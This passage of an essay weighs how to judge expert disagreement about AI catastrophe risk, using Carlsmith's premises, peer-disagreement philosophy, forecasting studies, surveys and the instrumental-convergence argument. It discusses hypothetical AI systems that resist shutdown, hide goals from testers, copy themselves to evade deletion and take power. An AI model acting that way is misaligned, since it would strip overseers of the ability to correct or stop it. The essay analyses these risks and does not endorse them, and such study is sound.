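Lifland estimated a 30% chance that all six premises are true and a 35–40% chance of any AI catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that a state where nobody deploys such systems is important, but he thought that focusing on win states more broadly would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that does what they want.

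Carlsmith's main reply to Soares is that some claims do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. When one factor affects several premises, he would make it a separate premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been whether Trump was an unusually good campaigner.

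The fallacy probably explains only part of the gap between Carlsmith and his critics. Soares reached 69% using Carlsmith's own list, so the list doesn't prevent a high answer. If Carlsmith's estimates had drifted toward the middle, his three-premise check should also have produced a higher total. It didn't, though the check was weak. But Soares may well be right that 40% is too low for disempowerment once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and you can only settle that by thinking about the premise itself.

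### What a direct estimate can hide

Someone who knows about the multiple-stage fallacy can guard against it by asking the conditional questions carefully. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the case for doom into five stages, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier safeguards had failed, and got a 2.6% chance of doom. He thought this protected him from the fallacy. Harms replied that people can say they are conditioning on the earlier stages without adjusting their estimates enough, and that the five stages left out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing power to AI. Harms could not have identified these possible mistakes from the 2.6% figure alone.

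Direct estimates also have biases. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Lewis himself defended dividing questions into parts. He wrote that good forecasters often do it, and that it works in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A quarrel between two countries makes war feel likely until you ask about each step that would lead to it. Carlsmith added that if you never divide a claim, you may not notice how many things it requires. When 21 superforecasters later reviewed his report, they answered an extra question about the fallacy, and their direct estimate differed from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

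*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing several routes to an outcome can mislead in the opposite direction. If you name ten independent routes to catastrophe and give each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance of at least one is 40%. A person who says "40%" without showing their working may have done this in their head.

The most serious weakness of weighing only overall conclusions is that people can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons, known as spurious agreement. Dunn and Petrov both said 9%, but Dunn expects alignment to be hard and Petrov expects it to be easy. If Dunn is right about alignment, and Petrov is right that developers would miss the kind of problem that arises, the chance of serious failures is 81%. An outsider who saw only the two estimates would take their agreement as a reason for confidence in 9%, and couldn't tell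 whether to spend money on alignment research or on making developers more careful.

When it is unclear who the experts are, Lewis suggests a compromise in which you use your own judgment to work out how the considerations fit together, but defer to others on how much weight each one deserves. He notes that before spaceflight, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration a rocket would need, but astronomers weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it. Someone who deferred to astronomers on space travel as a whole would have trusted them on a question outside their expertise.

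## The view that no fair ranking can be made

Ranking the camps on each subclaim and weighing their overall conclusions both require you to judge how reliable other people are. On a third view, nobody can do this fairly in a dispute as deep as the one about AI. One argument for this view, from Elga, is that people who disagree about enough connected questions have no neutral ground from which to assess each other. Another is that AI risk has no experts, because no established field studies it.

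### Elga's argument from allied questions

Elga holds that peers' opinions deserve equal weight. This seems to require you to give up your opinions on nearly every political and philosophical question, because clever, well-informed people disagree about them. He replies that you seldom have reason to count such people as peers.

He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, as Independence requires, she expects Beth to be the one who is wrong. By contrast, if a friend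 gets a different answer from yours to 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge the friend's arithmetic by their training and past results, without relying on your own answer.

Ann's low opinion of Beth may look unfair because it assumes that Ann is right about souls, infants and rights, which Beth disputes. Perhaps Ann should treat these issues as one question and set aside her views on all of them. Then, the objection goes, she would have to count Beth as a peer and suspend judgment.

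Elga replies that once Ann has set that much aside, there is "no fact of the matter" about how reliable she thinks Beth is. If you know Jennifer Lopez personally and have also read about her in the tabloids, you can say what you think of her apart from the tabloid stories. But you can't say what you would think of her apart from your beliefs that the Earth exists and that humans have bodies, because too much of your other reasoning depends on them. Ann's views on the cluster are a large and central part of her moral and political outlook, so she can't cleanly set them aside either.

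Ann may still know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism. To use that knowledge, Ann would need an opinion on whether people with those talents tend to be right about ethics, and Elga thinks this opinion is also part of the outlook she has set aside.

Ann can therefore either keep her views on the allied questions and rank Beth below herself, in which case Beth can do the same to her, or set those views aside and have no ranking. Neither option gives them a ranking they could both accept.

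Elga doesn't apply this argument to every controversy. If Ann and Beth shared much of their outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well count Beth as a peer, and would then have to move toward Beth's view. He thinks the argument works for hotly contested factual claims as well as moral ones. If he is right, it could apply to AI.

### How much common ground a ranking needs

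Katia Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends much of Elga's argument but makes it a matter of degree. The more someone disagrees with you, the less common ground you have for assessing them, and the weaker your reason to count them as a peer. A dispute about abortion should trouble you most when it is with a friend who shares the rest of your moral outlook, less when it is with a political opponent, and least when it is with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question.

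This awkwardly makes the people who challenge your outlook most thoroughly the easiest to ignore. Vavova answers that you have no independent reason to count Clarisse as either a peer or an inferior. The theory of conciliation doesn't cover such cases. Whether you may stay confident depends on the rest of your evidence.

Vavova then compares two rules. Under a strict rule, you must move toward another person's opinion unless you have independent reason to think you are more reliable. Under a looser rule, you must move only if you have good independent reason to think they are at least as reliable as you. The rules conflict when you have no independent reason either way. She prefers the looser rule because of Zelda, an imaginary person who disagrees with you about everything, even whether snow is white. You could not show on independent grounds that you are a better judge than Zelda, so under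 the strict rule you would have to give up nearly all your beliefs.

Nathan King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer Is Hard to Find*, also thinks that peers are rare, but he finds this less reassuring. He adds to a definition like Kelly's the condition that both people must have good reason to think they meet it. He imagines two philosophers who read the same work on free will, attend the same conferences and log their hours until their logs match. Hardly anyone does this, and even these two might have different intuitions. The most straightforward way to find out whether someone assesses evidence as well as you do is to check their track record, which is often hard to obtain.

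One objection is that approximate equality should be enough to make two people peers. King replies with a case of two detectives who share all their evidence except one clue, which only one of them has and which proves the defendant guilty. If they still count as peers, the detective with the clue can reasonably ignore a peer's disagreement.

King's argument about shared evidence matters less under Elga's definition, but the problem with track records remains. Betts (2023) builds on King's paper in a dissertation, *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, and argues that good judges of peerhood are also hard to find.

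King finds it hard to see how you can rationally keep a belief if you can't tell whether your evidence and methods are better than your opponent's, even if that opponent isn't your peer. This is close to the strict rule that Vavova rejects, but her objection depends on Zelda, and nobody in the AI debate is much like Zelda. Both camps accept the same arithmetic, most of the same science and ordinary standards of evidence. If King's rule applied only to people with that much in common, it would not lead to general scepticism, but it would require many members of both camps to be less confident.

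Some philosophers think a fair ranking is possible even in a bitter moral dispute. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Ben Sherman tentatively argues that many supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can deny that their opponents are peers on those issues.

### Clusters of opinion about AI

Suppose Farah is in the concerned camp and Brandt is in the sceptical camp. Farah thinks advanced AI systems will have goals of their own, resist being switched off and hide this from testers. Brandt thinks they will remain tools that operators can switch off, and that any faults will show up early. Because they disagree on these allied questions, each ranks the other as an inferior on the chance of catastrophe. They could set those questions aside and compare qualifications, but they disagree about what the qualifications are worth, as with Beth's talent for film criticism. Farah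 thinks the best judges are people who have spent years studying how agents behave, and Brandt thinks they are people who have spent years building AI systems.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that real opinions cluster in roughly this way, but it counted correlations as weak as 0.25, so plenty of people may hold mixed views. Someone who expects AI systems to have goals but also expects operators to keep control of them partly agrees with both camps.

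Elga's argument is also about people who already have firm opinions on the whole cluster. If you have never thought about whether trained systems have goals, you have no view on it to set aside. You are in the position King describes, where you could assess the two camps with enough evidence but have little of it.

The AI dispute also seems more factual than the abortion dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that the two sides differ mainly about causes, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are, rather than about morality. Vavova points out that some apparently moral disputes are factual too. For example, people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters crime.

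But people can't always settle a factual dispute. Vavova adds that even on deterrence there may be too many charts and graphs to assess, and political leanings may bias how people read them. According to *Why They Disagree*, opposing experts on AI risk converged little in an earlier project, despite months of structured discussion.

### Peerhood on the parts that can be checked

Experiments can settle some AI subclaims, and time will settle others. For example, researchers can test whether training a present-day model against visible power-seeking also reduces its power-seeking when it appears to be unobserved. Suppose Farah and Brandt have each predicted the results of 60 such experiments. They disagreed about 20, and each was right about 10 of those. They now have good reason to count each other as peers on the next experiment, whatever they think about catastrophe. A few of the questions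 related to abortion can also be settled in these ways, such as the age at which humans begin to feel pain, but no experiment could show whether rights matter much in the correct ethical theory.

Farah could accept Brandt as a peer on experiments with present models and still expect him to be wrong about systems far more capable than people. She may think those systems will behave in ways that present ones don't, and so doubt that his record is good evidence of how well he can predict them. Brandt may think it is. Because they disagree about this, being peers on the experiments does not automatically make them peers on later systems.

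They also have to agree in advance on what a result would show. If a model disables its off switch in 8% of test runs, they can agree that the rate is above 5% and still disagree about whether the model wants to survive, because Brandt can say that it was imitating stories about robots. Wording a question precisely enough for an experiment to answer it may make the answer less informative about catastrophe.

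Dividing the dispute can still help with some subclaims that nobody can check. Elga's argument applies where a question is closely connected to other disputed questions, and some AI subclaims are less connected than others. If Farah and Brandt agree about how governments handled past pandemics and financial crises, they could be peers on how governments would respond to an AI disaster, provided they first agreed on what the disaster was like. Each experiment that changes one of their minds would also give them more common ground for judging each other on the remaining questions.

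Dividing the dispute into separate questions makes it easiest to judge who is a peer where there are results to compare. Such judgments are less secure where they rely on a subclaim being separate enough from the other disputed claims. Dividing the dispute helps least with the central disagreement, about what goals very capable systems would have, because that question is tied to nearly everything else in dispute.

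### Whether anyone is an expert on AI risk

Someone who accepts all this might still say that neither camp deserves to rank higher, because neither has any real experts. A well-known source for this claim is Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, written when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. It discusses when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, will arrive, and whether this could be the most important century for humanity. Karnofsky wrote that these topics "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them".

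He argued that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will come. He particularly objected to relying only on AI researchers, which he compared to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, he said, but forecasting is a different activity from building new systems. He also doubted that the question suits an academic field. For example, political scientists mostly study how governments and voters interact, and other people build the models that predict elections. He conceded that climate scientists do a lot of forecasting.

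Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to withhold judgment until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus. He agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. But he argued that if greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist yet, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions. He also argued that people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem.

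He also thought publishing the argument was the best way to find out what was wrong with it. When he and his colleagues first took it to AI researchers and economists, their version was too imprecise for anyone to refute. They then wrote technical reports and commissioned outside reviews, which he thought revealed no fatal flaw. He admitted that the people with the best objections might find the idea too silly to engage with.

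These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but you can't use them to decide which camp to believe, because a sceptic could accept all of them and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%.

The lack of a field doesn't make the camps equally reliable. One person can be more reliable than another on a question even if neither is an expert. If two tourists are lost in a city, neither is an expert on its streets, but the one with the map is the better guide.

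People can also be competent on the parts of a question when no field covers the whole. Nobody is an expert on whether a particular town will still exist in 2150, but seismologists understand the fault beneath it and hydrologists understand its river. Karnofsky's essay supports this reply, because he lists the questions behind his forecast and the subjects they draw on. Comparing AI models with brains requires neuroscience as well as AI, and judging whether economic growth could become explosive requires growth economics and economic history. Neuroscientists and economists reviewed the reports on those subjects. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check of the essay, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports.

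That reply works only for the parts that some discipline covers. Even there, the reviewers vouched for separate reports, which Karnofsky himself combined into a forecast. For hybridized questions, a specialist in one subject may not be able to check the combined result.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in the concerned camp, thinks the relevant experts do exist. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that many sceptics are the "wrong experts", because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. He is right that these are different skills, but a cybersecurity expert can point to attacks they predicted or stopped. AI safety researchers can point to similar successes with faults in present systems, but not with an AI takeover, so his comparison gives you more reason to defer to them about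 those faults than about a takeover.

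## On which subclaims the two camps disagree

You only need to rank the two camps on a subclaim if they disagree about it. If both think powerful AI will very probably arrive this century, you can accept that without deciding which of them knows more. So it helps to find out where they disagree first.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, revised September 2026) analyses nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models worked through the interviews separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest said about AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed.

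The models sorted the premises into five types. A *factual* premise is about the present or past, such as "AI systems sometimes deceive their testers", and a *forecast* is about the future. A *causal* premise is about what causes what, such as "competition makes companies skip safety tests". An *evaluative* premise is about whether something is good or bad, and a *definitional* premise is about what a word means.

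On existential risk, the models identified 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified 82% of the pairs as inconsistent. They then searched the inconsistent pairs for the particular claims that conflicted.

The researchers call a conflict a *root divergence* if it doesn't depend on any other conflict between the same two arguments. Suppose two guests disagree about whether to pause AI research, but only because one of them expects AI to escape human control. If they agreed about escape, they would also agree about the pause, so only their disagreement about escape is a root divergence.

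| Type of premise | Base rate: share of all premises in the arguments compared | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The base rate is how common each type of premise would be among the roots if guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise. They disagreed about forecasts at more than twice the base rate and about facts at half the base rate. Causal claims were the largest source of disagreement, but they were also common in the arguments.

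Values made up a smaller share of root disagreements than their base rate. When the researchers counted every divergence instead of only the roots, values made up 16.1%, almost exactly their base rate. So the guests do disagree about values, but many of those disagreements follow from different beliefs about what AI will do.

A text-based method could miss disagreements about values, because speakers often don't state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. The researchers reply that the same method did find value disagreements about AI companions, where about 30% of the roots were evaluative. It may still miss some about existential risk. On the other hand, the researchers coded as evaluative a few disputes about what counts as good evidence, so not all of the 11% is about morality.

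The percentages are rough. Two doctoral students checked the arguments the models extracted from 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They didn't check how the models compared arguments, which is harder. On existential risk, both of the first two models found the conflict in 74% of cases and located it in exactly the same premises in 60%. The guests also came from one podcast, which leans toward science and technology, and people don't always say in an interview what persuaded them.

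### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One opposing pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence for good is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of which were roots. One root concerns a forecast. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so developers can add safeguards at each step. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves and nobody can guarantee how they will behave. Another root is causal. LeCun thinks many groups will build AI, so people could use good systems against any that go rogue, while Yampolskiy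 thinks humanity would get no second chance. The models classed the last root as factual. LeCun says countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy says this history doesn't apply to a mistake you can't recover from.

According to the models, the other four disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed about the forecast. For example, LeCun thinks developers can keep AI safe by adding safeguards as it improves, while Yampolskiy thinks lasting safety would require software that stays free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

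I'm not sure the sorting is right here, and the doubt matters for the totals.

Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive gradually and still think that no complex software stays free of bugs for a century, so agreeing about the forecast wouldn't settle that dispute. The supposedly factual root may also be closer to a forecast, since LeCun and Yampolskiy may well agree about the history of technology and disagree only about whether it is a good guide to AI. If the models classified other pairs' disagreements the same way, plain facts account for less than 19% of the disagreement.

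### Where causal claims belong

Causal claims are the largest group of roots. Each belongs to one of the four kinds of subclaim (facts about machine learning, concepts about agents, forecasts and values), depending on what evidence could settle it.

The claim that training a model against visible power-seeking makes it seek power less is causal, and researchers can test it on current models, so it belongs with the facts about machine learning. LeCun's claim that good AI systems would defeat rogue ones is also causal, but it depends on which companies and states have the strongest systems at the time. Nobody can test his claim in advance, so we should treat it as a forecast when deciding whom to trust.

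Other causal claims are partly conceptual. In Koçak, Puranam and Truong's catalogue of causal arguments, the most common pessimistic one, made by 12 speakers, is that a very capable system with the wrong goals would seek resources and its own survival, and would push humanity aside. This relies on instrumental convergence. Five optimists argued that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, and that AI systems won't have it because people design them. To judge between these arguments, you need to know both what follows from merely having goals and what training produces.

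The 40% therefore covers claims that need quite different experts, so it doesn't make sense to ask which camp is better at causal claims in general. The published totals don't show how the 40% divides among those claims.

### Two months of organised argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group had 11 specialists, whom the Institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptical group had two specialists and nine superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

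The median concerned participant initially gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and ended at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

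The Institute defined an existential catastrophe very narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its economic output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would satisfy Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment but not the Institute's definition. One reader of the Institute's summary thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore doesn't measure how far the groups disagree about Carlsmith's conclusion.

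The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and also included the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The median concerned participant put the probability at 40% and the median sceptic at 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics.

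But the two camps expected very different things to follow. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen by 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

The Institute traced the remaining disagreement to four questions about how soon AI will be far better than people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The first question resembles Carlsmith's timelines premise but concerns much stronger systems than that premise does. The other three relate mainly to alignment difficulty, high-impact failures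 and disempowerment.

### Evidence that would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

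An example from the Institute shows why even a fairly informative crux resolves so little of the disagreement. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to the crux question will be yes. A no would lower the sceptic's risk estimate to about 0.4%, and a yes would raise it to about 3.4%, which is still far below a risk estimate of 20%.

An ambiguously worded crux can also hide a disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoid being shut down" meant. An AI system might do this by renting space from several cloud providers and starting a new copy whenever someone deleted an old one. Or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder.

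The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment and how research on it would go, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Neither group would learn much from AI's economic effects in the next few years, although people often argue about those effects.

This reflected a disagreement about how to estimate risk, which Carlsmith's premises don't cover. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. This disagreement makes partial deference harder, because if you adopt the sceptics' estimate for disempowerment, you may be relying on their distrust of long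 arguments, which would also lower your estimate for alignment difficulty.

### Agreement about the present

The public and people who build AI also disagree more about the future than about the present. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups had similar opinions of what AI can do now, but 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

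In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So people can agree about causes but make different forecasts because they disagree about how far AI will advance.

The staff and the public don't correspond to the two camps, because the survey was about the economy, and someone who expects AI to make great discoveries may still think it safe. The groups also differ more in their experience of present AI than in their opinion of it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff may have seen something the public hasn't, or they may be assuming that other jobs are like their own.

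### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his premises, so you can compare their estimates directly. The table includes the ten reviewers who gave a clear figure for each of the first five premises. It leaves out Soares, who divided the argument differently, and an anonymous computer scientist who skipped the premise on alignment difficulty. The overall estimates also reflect the final premise, on which most reviewers gave figures close to Carlsmith's.

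| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
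| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| *Median of the four above 5%* | 70% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 85% | 72% | 21% |
| *Median of the six below 5%* | 42.5% | 80% | 35% | 45% | 40% | 1.25% |

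If you split the reviewers at Carlsmith's own 5% estimate, the two groups hardly differ on incentives. They differ a good deal on everything else, most of all on alignment difficulty, where the more worried group's median is about twice the other's. With only ten reviewers, the ranking of the other premises by size of disagreement could easily be due to chance. All but one of the reviews had appeared by the end of 2022, so the gap over timelines may have changed the most since then.

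The reviewers with low totals disagree with one another at least as much as with the worried reviewers. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070, partly because he suspected that developers would first have to understand AI systems' goals. But if such systems were built and were hard to align, he was almost sure that they would do serious damage. The engineer, who worked on an AI research team, gave a 90% chance that such systems could be built by 2070 and the highest figure in the table for alignment difficulty. But the engineer was optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, because early warnings would give people time to fix the problem.

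Other reviewers had different reasons. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner mainly hoped that people would correct problems after something had gone wrong, with help from other AI systems, computer security and control over AI chips. Garfinkel's reason is mostly about machine learning, while Aschenbrenner's is mostly a forecast of how people would respond.

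A reviewer's discipline is a poor guide to their conclusion. Levinstein, Tarsney, Wallace and Thorstad are all philosophers, and their overall estimates run from 12% to 0.00002%, a 600,000-fold range. Levinstein and Thorstad both gave 75% for timelines. Most of the gap between them comes from alignment difficulty, where Levinstein's figure is 650 times Thorstad's, and disempowerment, where it is 100 times Thorstad's.

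Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and was sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently. In a later paper (2026), Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the case for worry. Garfinkel also doubted instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it, but still gave alignment difficulty a probability of 15%, 150 times Thorstad's figure.

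## Machine learning and the nature of agents: who is better placed

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about how difficult alignment is, which is partly a question about machine learning and partly one about agents. There is some evidence, though it is thin, that the sceptical camp are better judges of machine learning and the concerned camp better judges of agents. If so, you could defer to each camp on its own subject, but the people who now run the most relevant experiments don't fit this pattern.

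### What AI experts know about each other's subjects

The most direct evidence is Field's 2025 survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or roughly ten people, did safety research. Most of those ten had been on the same fellowship in Cambridge. The averages Field reports for safety researchers' opinions are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions.

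Field asked people how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning.

| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | agents with different goals seeking the same means | 63% |
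| Coherent extrapolated volition | having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | a basic way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | a way to model variables that each depend on their neighbours | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |

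The safety researchers knew the safety terms much better than everyone else, and were slightly less familiar with the harder machine-learning terms. So each group knows its own subject best, but the safety researchers seem to know more about machine learning than most machine-learning researchers know about safety.

The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term.

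Field also found two clusters of opinion. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tend to think that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Elga's argument about allied questions depends on clusters like these.

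People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity were associated with only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among those who knew the concept well, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

### Why familiarity isn't accuracy

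Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, but the survey supports this only weakly. The safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.27. If the seven to ten safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence about two points higher than everyone else did, they could account for most of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already find AI worrying have more reason to read about it.

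Field had each participant read a short passage, and some read one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that summarised the case for worry. Opinions hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main reason people were sceptical, you would expect a larger effect, although a few minutes of reading doesn't teach people much.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show who was right, because none of Field's questions tested whether beliefs were correct. A homeopath can explain succussion, the vigorous shaking of a remedy between dilutions, and most chemists can't, but the chemists are still better judges of whether the remedy works. People can also understand something without knowing its name. Many engineers must have minimised empirical risk for years without calling it that. Similarly, 51% of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though only 37% knew even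 a little about instrumental convergence.

Unfamiliarity with an argument does matter, though, because you can't have found the flaw in an argument you don't know. A machine-learning professor who has only heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" has no special standing to dismiss the idea, and a philosopher who has spent a year on it is probably better placed on the conceptual question. But that advantage comes from having studied the argument, so a fair comparison of the two camps has to be between the people in each who have studied it.

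### The argument and the theorem

The usual statement of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's, has two steps. First, some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Russell's example, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats, is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Second, many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things.

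*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form, and the version published in 2021 has become the standard reference. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and it values these outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 points, in an order you don't know. In four of the six possible assignments of points, the agent gets the most by staying on. If there were 99 rooms, that would be true in 99% of the possible assignments.

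Turner and colleagues extend this to agents that make many choices in a row. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the agent's power in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s if it always acted optimally, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

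The theorem concerns a choice between two actions, where the options that follow the first include a copy of all the options that follow the second. If neither set of options can be reached by another route, then of all the ways to shuffle any given rewards among the states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. Since an agent that is switched off has only one option, most reward functions make staying on the best choice.

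This result applies to agents that always act optimally in environments with the right symmetry. It doesn't cover the imperfect systems that training produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They expected later work to extend the theory to learned behaviour, and made no claim about when power-seeking by large AI systems might become plausible.

### What the philosophers found

Few people dispute the first step of Bostrom's argument, and most critics focus on the second. Thorstad points out that he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about things besides money. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that even an agent with a single goal may have no reason to gather resources. If its goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

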